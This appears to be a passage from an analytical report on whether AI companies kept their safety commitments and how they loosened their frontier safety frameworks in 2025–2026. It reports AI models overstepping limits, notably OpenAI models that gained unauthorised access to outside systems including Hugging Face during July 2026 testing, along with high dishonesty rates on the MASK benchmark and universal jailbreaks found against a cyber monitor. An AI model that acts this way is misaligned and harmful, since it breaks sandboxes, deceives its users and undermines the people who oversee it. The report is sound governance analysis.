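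By 9 May, when people had been using the model for about six weeks, Google had added those results to the card. The model had not reached any of the thresholds in Google's framework, but it had triggered an early warning, which Google sets well below the threshold, for its ability to help with cyberattacks. In response, Google planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

Google had also promised a full technical report once the model was generally available. It made the model generally available on 17 June, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, and published the report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), later that month. Google therefore kept to its own timetable, which did not count a "preview" as the full release. Sixty British lawmakers rejected that reading in an August open letter, reported by Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.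 They accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments and asked it to define deployment as when the public can use a model.

The lawmakers' definition makes more sense, because a dangerous model can do harm during a preview. But neither the White House nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for reports, so Google could be late by any ordinary standard and still claim it had kept its pledge. SB 53 later set a deadline.

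Google was also slow to keep another Seoul promise, to explain what part outsiders had played in the testing. In April it did not answer when journalists asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. In August it told Nolan that the British institute had.

OpenAI, by contrast, did not plan to publish a card for GPT-4.1 at all. Its spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model "is not a frontier model" (reproduced by AllSides, 2025). A comparison that Google published in May partly supports this. GPT-4.1 answered 66% of a set of very difficult science questions correctly, against 83% for OpenAI's o3 and 84% for the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The White House commitment covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier, so OpenAI probably did not break it.

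Kahn and Nolan point out that nobody outside OpenAI could still tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed the company's risk threshold. OpenAI had promoted the model as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety report had identified some risks below that threshold. OpenAI then added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. This made the model available to far more people than the software developers it was built for.

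xAI had the weakest excuse. Elon Musk, its chief executive, presented Grok 4 on 9 July as "better than Ph.D. level", in the words of Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), so the company could hardly argue that the model was too ordinary to need a report. It did not reply when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether a system card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results.

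xAI called biology the area of highest concern in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71%, depending on the version, on a test of practical virology problems where human experts score 22%. xAI had added filters against biological and chemical weapons by the time it wrote the card. However, the card describes the model as of late August, so it doesn't establish how well protected Grok 4 was when customers first got it in July.

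### Promises kept

Trackers and journalists mostly record failures, such as missing reports, because punctual reports aren't news. A list of scandals therefore doesn't show how often companies publish on time.

Four OpenAI launches in early 2025 give a fairer picture. OpenAI published the *GPT-4.5 System Card* with the model, even though it described the model as a research preview, and reported that it had carried out extensive safety evaluations before deployment. It also released o3 and o4-mini with a system card. The card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, came weeks late. GPT-4.1, released two days before o3 and o4-mini, had no card.

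xAI also improved. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, includes tests that the company ran before release. That was after the EU's duties had begun, so it is weaker evidence of what xAI would have done voluntarily. The Grok 4 card came after that date as well, but the EU had given models already on the market until August 2027 to comply.

Critics found Meta's model card for Llama 4 about as thin as Google's first one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic went beyond its promises by publishing a web page that listed every voluntary commitment it had made and what it had done about each. The researchers recommended that other companies do the same, but noted that the page did not prove Anthropic met their standard.

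### The record for each kind of promise

Companies were more likely to keep a promise to publish information when it helped them sell the model. All sixteen companies in the White House study reported their models' capabilities, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got credit for reporting safety evaluations in Wang and colleagues' indicator table. The leading developers usually published something about their most powerful models, though sometimes weeks after people started using them.

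It is much harder to tell whether companies kept their promises to test. Google's and xAI's later model cards contain real results, so both companies had probably done some testing. But results published in May or August don't show that the companies had them before release, when they could still have changed the decision to release. OpenAI and Anthropic offered better evidence, since they had signed agreements giving the US government's AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

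The record on safeguards is weak even where outsiders can see them. Companies averaged only 34% on the commitment to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, and this low score is hard to blame on secrecy because such a scheme works only if people know about it. Too little is public about the security of model weights to tell whether a company neglected it or kept its measures private.

Outsiders can hardly judge how well companies have kept the promise to pause, but they can check whether companies wrote it into their frameworks. The last column of the table uses METR's review of the frameworks as of December 2025, when some companies had already revised theirs.

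| Company | White House score | Seoul framework | What the framework has conditions for halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | Development and deployment |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | Development and deployment |
| Google | 77% | Yes | Development and deployment |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes | Development and deployment |
| Amazon | 67% | Yes | Deployment |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | Development and deployment |
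| IBM | 53% | Summary of existing practices | None |
| Nvidia | 50% | Yes | Development |
| Cohere | 43% | Yes | Neither |
| Inflection | 37% | No | None |
| xAI | Did not sign | Yes, finished six months late | Deployment |
| Mistral AI | Did not sign | No | None |

Only six of the twenty Seoul signatories had written conditions for halting both development and deployment: the five in the table and the Emirati company G42. The companies with the best White House scores also tended to make the fullest promises after Seoul. This is some evidence that companies differ consistently, although writing a lot of policy documents raises a company's score on both measures.

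All twelve frameworks explain how the company will update them, so on paper companies kept the promise to account for changes better than the promise to pause. Whether they kept it in practice is harder to judge from a snapshot, because a company can follow its update procedure and still use it to weaken a commitment. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it openly dropped persuasion from the risks it would assess before release. According to Kahn and Nolan, some experts praised the company for its transparency about the process, while the changes alarmed others.

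## Whether companies followed their frameworks when a model reached a threshold

In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. A company in that position can easily keep its promises about dangerous models. Over the next sixteen months, several companies' models reached or came close to a threshold, so we can compare what those companies had written with what they did.

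Five cases led to disputes. In some, the company's rule was ambiguous, in others, outsiders lacked the evidence to judge whether the company had followed its rule, and in one, the company plainly did not keep to a number it had set for itself.

| Date | Model | Company's rule | Possible penalties at the time | What the dispute turns on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 | Deploy only if the model lies on less than half of a test | None | Plain departure |
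| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Add safeguards against misalignment | California | Wording, then missing evidence |
| 12 February 2026 | Google's updated Gemini 3 Deep Think | Evaluate material increases in performance | California | Missing evidence |
| July 2026 | Two OpenAI models in internal tests | Halt development at the Critical level | California | Wording and missing evidence |
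| August 2026 | OpenAI's Astra | Halt development at the Critical level | California and EU | Wording |

The EU's duties for new models had begun before all five cases, but the European Commission could not fine anyone until 2 August 2026.

### xAI and the 50% limit

xAI (2025) published its finished Risk Management Framework on 20 August 2025. One of its rules concerned the risk of losing control of a model. xAI would deploy a system only if its dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

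MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that measures whether a model will lie under pressure. In one question, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The testers also ask the model in a neutral setting and compare the two answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure. Refusals and evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model can lie on well under half the questions and still be honest on less than half. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that Grok 2 lied on 63% of the questions and was honest on only 14%.

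About a week after publishing the rule, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that can call tools and work through a task step by step (*Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card*, 2025). *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports from the card that the model's dishonesty rate was 71.9%, when the rule required a rate below 50%.

xAI gave two reasons for releasing the model anyway. It was less capable than Grok 4 in areas that criminals could misuse, and xAI did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant. Critics replied that the rule made no exception for weaker models or for coding. Brittney Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project, adds that a model which acts on its own arguably poses a greater risk of loss of control than a chatbot does (Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*).

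xAI had a better defence in the framework itself. The last section allows that, for a particular type of release, the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". A coding model could count as a particular type of release. But xAI's example in that passage is a release to trusted parties who would use a model for cyberdefence, and the reasons that critics quote from the card are about low risk, not about benefits that outweigh a high one. If the clause did cover Grok Code Fast 1, it could cover almost any product, and the 50% limit would never bind.

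This is therefore the clearest departure of the five. It probably did little harm because, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues, the test has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. But xAI had chosen both the test and the threshold, and it disregarded them within days.

Grok 4.1, which xAI released later, narrowly met the limit. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives Grok 4.1 Thinking a dishonesty rate of 49%. The version that answers without reasoning first scored 46%, and Grok 4 had scored 43%. On 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 1.6 percentage points (√(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.016), so a slightly different set of questions could have put Grok 4.1 Thinking over the limit. Gallagher mistakenly reports the 49% as an "honesty rate", which would mean the model could have lied on as many as 51% of the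 questions and broken the limit.

Later scores may not be comparable with these, because xAI had switched to a modified version of MASK by the time it published the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026).

To limit misuse, the framework also required a model to answer fewer than 5% of restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI's filter for Grok 4.1 missed 3% of restricted biology prompts, which is within the limit, but it missed 20% when the testers added an attack designed to get past it. The model might still have refused some of the prompts that the filter missed. xAI never specified whether the limit applied to ordinary prompts or to attacks, so these figures don't show whether Grok 4.1 complied.

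### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. A model reaches High for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), published in November, rated that model below High but expected others to reach that threshold "in the near future". Eleven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to pass all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. It completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios in simulated networks (80%), compared with 53% for its predecessor. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company wasn't certain that the model was High but could not rule it out, so it treated the model as High as a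 precaution.

The framework requires OpenAI to take four actions at that rating. Three are to protect the model's weights, guard against misuse by customers and help improve cyberdefence. The fourth, which is disputed, is to have safeguards against misalignment that meet OpenAI's High standard, described in Appendix C.2, for "large-scale internal deployment".

A misaligned model pursues something its developers did not intend, for instance by sabotaging their research. OpenAI monitored the behaviour of the copies of GPT-5.3-Codex that its own staff used, but only after they had acted. It acknowledged in the system card that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough for a Safeguards Report, the document in which the company shows that its protections are sufficient.

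OpenAI answered that it did not need those safeguards yet. It wrote in a note in the card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

The disputed sentence mentions the scale of internal deployment but sets no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the neighbouring column of the framework's table, where OpenAI describes the risks of a High model. OpenAI can reasonably argue that the two columns should be read together, because the safeguards are meant to address the risk, and a model that cannot act for long on its own is unlikely to evade OpenAI's controls.

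Appendix C.2, which the disputed sentence cites, makes this argument much weaker. It lists five ways to show that the safeguards against misalignment are good enough, and one is to show that the model lacks autonomous capability. This suggests that the requirement applies even to models that lack that capability. To meet the requirement this way, OpenAI would need autonomy tests showing that the model cannot act as the threat model describes, and would have to make the case in a Safeguards Report for its internal Safety Advisory Group to review. It would not need the tests or the report if the requirement did not apply.

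Another table in the framework is also ambiguous. In the row on long-range autonomy, OpenAI promises a misalignment safeguards report "if a model has High or Critical capabilities" in any tracked area. This could apply to every High model, in which case OpenAI also owed a report for each model it had rated High for biology. Or it could apply only to High models with long-range autonomy, which fits OpenAI's account better. But then the separate sentence about cybersecurity would add very little, because an autonomous model rated High in any area would need a report anyway.

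On balance the critics' reading fits the text better, though the wording wasn't perfectly clear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary from before the dispute, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating but added "probably".

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, it has to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It had no robust test for this, so it relied on its own experts' judgment and on substitutes such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI wrote that the model's results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. Neither finding proves long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it, since that can include deceiving people where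 an attack requires it. But OpenAI applied a different standard of proof to autonomy than to cyber capability. It assumed the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, yet took the lack of evidence from its tests as grounds to assume that autonomy was absent.

The Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul signatories, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore violated SB 53, which had taken effect five weeks before the release. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of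 the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

The framework's wording cannot settle whether the conduct in the complaint breached SB 53. The law exempts some statements made in good faith, but not a failure to follow the framework. If the critics read the framework correctly, an honest mistake about its meaning might not protect OpenAI. However, OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the statutory term "critical safety incidents". If OpenAI relies on that document to comply with SB 53, breaching the Preparedness Framework might not breach the statute.

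### Deep Think and the earlier model's tests

On 12 February 2026, a week after OpenAI's release, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for harder reasoning problems. Gallagher is the main source for what followed, and her organisation took part in the argument.

Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. That looks like a material increase in the ordinary sense of the term. But the comparison may exaggerate the update's effect, because Deep Think is a reasoning mode, and a reasoning mode can outscore the ordinary version of the same model.

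When The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. When asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had also run "additional safety evaluations" and that these had confirmed the model's safety before launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro since the update, and that people had therefore used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited its predecessor's evaluations.

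The timing supports her inference but doesn't prove it. Google could have built both products from shared improvements, or prepared the Gemini 3.1 Pro card for a different model from the one behind Deep Think. Its two replies could also both be true, because Google could have believed the old evaluations were enough and still run more. If it ran the new ones before 12 February, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the update, even though the public could not see the results.

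To settle this, Google would have to disclose which model Deep Think used on 12 February and when the company ran the additional evaluations. The choice of model also matters for SB 53's deadline for transparency reports. If Deep Think was running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model card was late, because it appeared a week later. If it was running on Gemini 3 Pro, the question would be whether the update had modified that model enough to require a new report.

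### The July incident and the Critical threshold

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that other frontier developers also faced scrutiny after models got out of their test environments.

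The incident raised the question of whether OpenAI already had a model at the Critical level. In the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two descriptions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish when someone gives it only a general goal.

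The required response is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security standards adequate for a Critical model. This requirement applies during development, so the fact that OpenAI was using one of the models only internally does not exempt it.

Several experts thought that the models had crossed the Critical threshold. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026), Calvin said that the internal model looked "awfully like" it met the Critical criteria, and Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, thought that a plain reading led to the same answer. But Johnston also noted that the criteria refer to "all severity levels", and the flaws that the models used may not have included the most severe kind, such as those that give an attacker deep control of an operating system.

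That objection affects only the first description. The second has no requirement about severity or "many" systems, so a single episode could meet it. Whether it did would depend on whether the attack was new and the targets were well defended, and OpenAI has not defined either term. One success also doesn't show how reliably a model can do something, and a threshold based on what a model "can" do doesn't specify whether it must succeed once in a hundred attempts or nearly every time.

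OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether the models were Critical. Two weeks later, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed "previous models", including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical. It did not name the unreleased model from the incident or explain how it had applied the definition of Critical to the incident. Without that explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI should have halted development in July.

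OpenAI's position was weaker on the lesser requirement from February. It had argued then that a High model needs misalignment safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and the models in the July incident reportedly operated on their own for days. By OpenAI's own reading, the safeguards now seemed to be required, and Johnston asked where they were.

OpenAI later wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It also concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. Customers were therefore using GPT-5.6 Sol with protections that OpenAI's own testers had left off. OpenAI could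 still argue that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment", because the framework doesn't define that phrase either.

### Whether OpenAI halted work on Astra

On 7 August 2026, five days after the EU gained the power to issue fines, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the July incident. On 1 September it confirmed the rating, the first Critical rating it had given a model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both hardened, and turned them into working attacks.

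There was no dispute about the rating this time, so the case shows how OpenAI interpreted "halt further development". On 7 August it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements. As of 18 August, a significant number of training and evaluation jobs were still on hold, but others that met the requirements had continued. OpenAI had also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, although that was in response to the July incident. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. By 1 September it considered Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

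OpenAI paused parts of Astra's development but never reported stopping all of it. It can defend this using the wording of its framework, which requires a halt only until the company has "specified" adequate standards. OpenAI had written new security requirements before it confirmed the Critical rating, so on this reading the required halt could end as soon as it began.

The defence depends on when the threshold took effect. In February OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that rating. If it had applied the same precaution to the halt, the halt would have begun on 7 August, when it was still putting its stricter controls in place. For models that are forecast to reach Critical but have not yet done so, the framework requires only additional safeguards during development, which OpenAI did add.

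OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August, Axios reported. When Astra approached the threshold, there was no published standard for Critical safeguards, so outsiders could not check the new measures against one. Within the same few weeks, OpenAI decided both what the standard should be and whether Astra met it.

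Even so, Astra is the best evidence among the five disputes that a threshold can change what a company does. The stricter controls delayed research, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models themselves. OpenAI also reported that in a test based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to access off-limits systems in 56% of runs, whereas Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own results, and the July incident would have given the company strong reasons to tighten security even without a framework or the threat of a fine.

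### When thresholds triggered the promised safeguards

Companies also activated safeguards without much argument. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI described the extra protections and testing it was preparing. The next month it released ChatGPT Agent, the first system it deployed as High in biology, with a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology, and a slower model then determines whether the answer is safe to show.

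OpenAI continued to apply its High safeguards for biology to later models, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.3-Codex, even though the evidence of danger was mixed. Both models beat the typical expert on a virology test but fell short of the median expert on questions about failed laboratory procedures. A company trying to avoid its own rule could have cited the weaker results.

Anthropic took a similar precaution in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security and with filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. Gallagher calls promises to add safeguards when a model reaches a threshold "if-then" commitments.

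GPT-5.3-Codex is also partly an example of a company following its framework. OpenAI installed safeguards against misuse, even as it argued that it didn't need the ones against misalignment. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and accounts, and asked people who often did high-risk security work to verify their identity. Fortune (2026) reported that at launch OpenAI also held back full access through its API, the interface that would let customers automate the model at scale.

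It is easier to confirm that a company installed a safeguard than that the safeguard is good enough. OpenAI's outside testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the cyber monitor and found six universal jailbreaks, methods that worked on all six of the forbidden requests they had to try. The UK AI Security Institute found another in about ten hours. That jailbreak succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks its testers had found did not justify delaying the release, partly because it had other layers of protection. Under the framework, the company's leadership makes that decision and can act without the Safety Advisory Group.

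In all these cases, the safeguards allowed the company to release its model. The rules that caused trouble would have been more disruptive. xAI's limit would have kept a finished product off the market, and a full halt at the Critical level would have stopped work on OpenAI's next flagship. A company can also avoid such a rule by deciding that its model has not reached the threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

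## How companies rewrote their frameworks as legal duties arrived

Anthropic responded to the pressure Karnofsky described by dropping the promise that caused it, a promise to stop training or deploying models it could not make safe. The change came in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also loosened their rules for withholding models between April 2025 and April 2026. The laws may have influenced some of these revisions, but several of the important changes came too early for the laws to be the whole explanation.

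### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had weakened this promise once before. In the first version, from September 2023, it committed to pause scaling its models, delay deploying them, or both, whenever it could not keep up with its own safety requirements. In October 2024 it changed this to a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies revise their frameworks, found no disclosure of the weaker wording in Anthropic's account.

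Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still allowed for a pause in training. If a model needed safeguards that weren't ready, the company would first use interim measures, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those were not enough, it would replace the model with a less capable one or delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable as the original until its security met the required standard.

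A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its standards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and make the case for regulation to the US government.

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic firmly promises to delay in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, for now defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

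- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It then delays development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It then delays until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

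Suppose Anthropic and three rivals all have highly capable models, and Anthropic cannot protect its weights from a foreign intelligence service. Two of the rivals have excellent safeguards and the third has almost none. Because Anthropic has no lead, the one unsafe rival is enough to release it from both promises.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic could report that a risk was high, argue that the benefits justified it and keep developing the model. This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, whose signatories agreed to continue developing a model only if the remaining risk stayed below their thresholds. The commitments did let companies change their approach if they explained the change publicly, and Anthropic explained its change at length.

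### What version 3.0 added

Anthropic introduced several new commitments in the same revision:

- It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its public models, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks, and explains why Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks.
- It will maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals against which it grades itself. One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic describes these as public goals, "not hard commitments".
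- It will have outside experts review a Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model and the redactions hide something important. In February 2026 none of its models had reached that level.
- Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company consults on policy changes, must approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors already pose.
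- It will make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

Anthropic also separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It now lists security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves among the recommendations. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI's comparison of the old and new policies, Williams and Freund point out that the company did not lower any existing protection. It kept the chemical and biological weapons safeguards it had activated in May 2025, and loosened only its promises for more capable models.

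Williams and Freund also list some less prominent removals from Anthropic's policy. Anthropic dropped its promise that once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company would make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyber operations, which it had listed as a capability to keep assessing. It did not explain in the policy why it removed these risks. Removing cyber operations was odd because OpenAI released its first model rated High for cybersecurity that same month.

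### Whether the promise was worth keeping

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing for himself, not the company. He argued partly that Anthropic could not have met the old requirements in time. Its leaders thought it reasonably likely that within two years their models would reach levels that called for protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection so quickly without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it almost as much.

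He also thought that a pause by Anthropic alone would do little good, because some competitors would treat it as an opportunity and Anthropic probably couldn't persuade governments that the danger justified stopping everyone else. He described a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but also can't show that it is high. His example was biology, where Anthropic still had no compelling evidence of high risk nine months after activating its stronger safeguards as a precaution, despite a large randomised trial.

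Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the argument more briefly to TIME, in remarks quoted by Futurism. He said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Karnofsky does think the old policy changed what Anthropic did. He believes it made the company's models harder to jailbreak for help with dangerous biology, because many teams had to cooperate on a goal that the leadership had publicly declared. He attributes most of that effect to the public goal rather than the threat of a pause, so he thinks an ambitious but achievable Roadmap could work as well or better, though he admits this is an open question.

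Many readers were angry about how Anthropic's staff had described the policy. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew bind him. Another objected that a company has not committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Karnofsky replied that his own writing had discussed escape clauses from the start, and accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding. Other commenters pointed to the money the company's leaders stood to make from its success.

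Williams and Freund criticised the revision at first but came to support it after studying it. They reasoned that Anthropic could have kept its public promise to pause and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause later, or dropped it openly, and they preferred the last. But they still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the promise would have brought far more scrutiny than publishing a report that admits to a high risk.

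The footnote supports Karnofsky's claim that the old promise was conditional, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about trust. People relied on the promise because staff presented it as firm. Karnofsky also writes that he doesn't believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. If he is right, the pause promise was always a poor guide to what Anthropic would do at a dangerous threshold, and version 3.0 made the text more accurate.

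### A separate framework for the law

Anthropic had already written another document to satisfy regulators when it dropped the promise. It published the first version of its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. When it announced version 3.0, the company named this framework as one of the public documents it uses to meet the requirements of laws such as SB 53 (Anthropic, 2026).

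According to Zhu, Anthropic set risk tiers in the compliance framework for four categories of "systemic risk", including harmful manipulation. "Systemic risk" is the EU's term, so Anthropic probably wrote the document with both the EU and California in mind. Anthropic also commits to test its security controls regularly, have them independently reviewed, and publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update. California could penalise Anthropic for breaking these commitments.

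Gallagher argues that this binds the company to very little. She describes the compliance framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. The Risk Reports, the Roadmap, the outside reviews and the promises to delay are in the policy, which Anthropic calls voluntary. If Anthropic skipped a Risk Report, it would break its own policy but probably not SB 53. Publishing a misleading one would carry greater legal risk, because the statute's ban on misleading statements could apply.

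Version 2.2 still included the pause promise when SB 53 took effect. But if the separate compliance framework was Anthropic's framework under the statute, the promise was not in the document California could enforce, and the company could drop it in February without triggering the statutory duty to justify material changes.

Gallagher regards this as an attempt by Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, to minimise its legal commitments. She adds that independent audits would not solve the problem, because the document is easy to follow and an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it.

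Anthropic says the two documents serve different purposes. It wanted to keep the voluntary policy focused on the worst risks, such as threats to human existence, a much narrower category than catastrophic risk as California defines it. Separating them also makes it safer to set ambitious goals in the Roadmap, because missing one is less likely to break the law.

That is a fair defence of the Roadmap, but it justifies the thin compliance framework less well, because Anthropic could have kept its uncertain goals separate and still attached firm safeguards to its risk tiers. The split is probably lawful, since SB 53 lets companies decide most of what their frameworks contain. But if California's legislators meant to hold companies to the promises already in their voluntary frameworks, the split defeats that purpose.

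Anthropic remained subject to some rules about unacceptable risks because it also signed the EU Code of Practice. Like Anthropic's voluntary policy, the Code lets the company judge which risks are acceptable, but it does not include the policy's exception for when competitors are careless.

OpenAI has a similar pair of documents, its Preparedness Framework and its Frontier Governance Framework. Zhu dates the second to 28 May 2026, almost four months after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Unless an earlier version existed, OpenAI could not have relied on it for that release, which makes the watchdog's complaint under SB 53 harder to dismiss.

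### Looser rules at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable protections, and it announced this change in its changelog. The company kept its rule to halt development at the Critical level, but the new clause could lower the standard its safeguards must meet before work resumes.

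Google DeepMind followed in September 2025 with version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. The new version lets the company consider, when deciding whether to deploy a model, how much risk it adds to what competitors' models already pose. It also makes one threshold vaguer. That threshold had covered AI that substantially accelerates AI development, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024. It now gives no number and refers only to "historical rates", although Google's announcement said that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

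In April 2026 Meta changed its measure for models at its High risk level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and recorded the change in its changelog. The practical change is smaller than the change in wording. Under the old text, Meta already had to reduce the risk to a moderate level, and under the new one it must have strong evidence that the safeguards withstand attack before it deploys such a model. Zhu counts this as a weakening because withholding the model is no longer the default, but notes that the change both loosened and tightened the rule.

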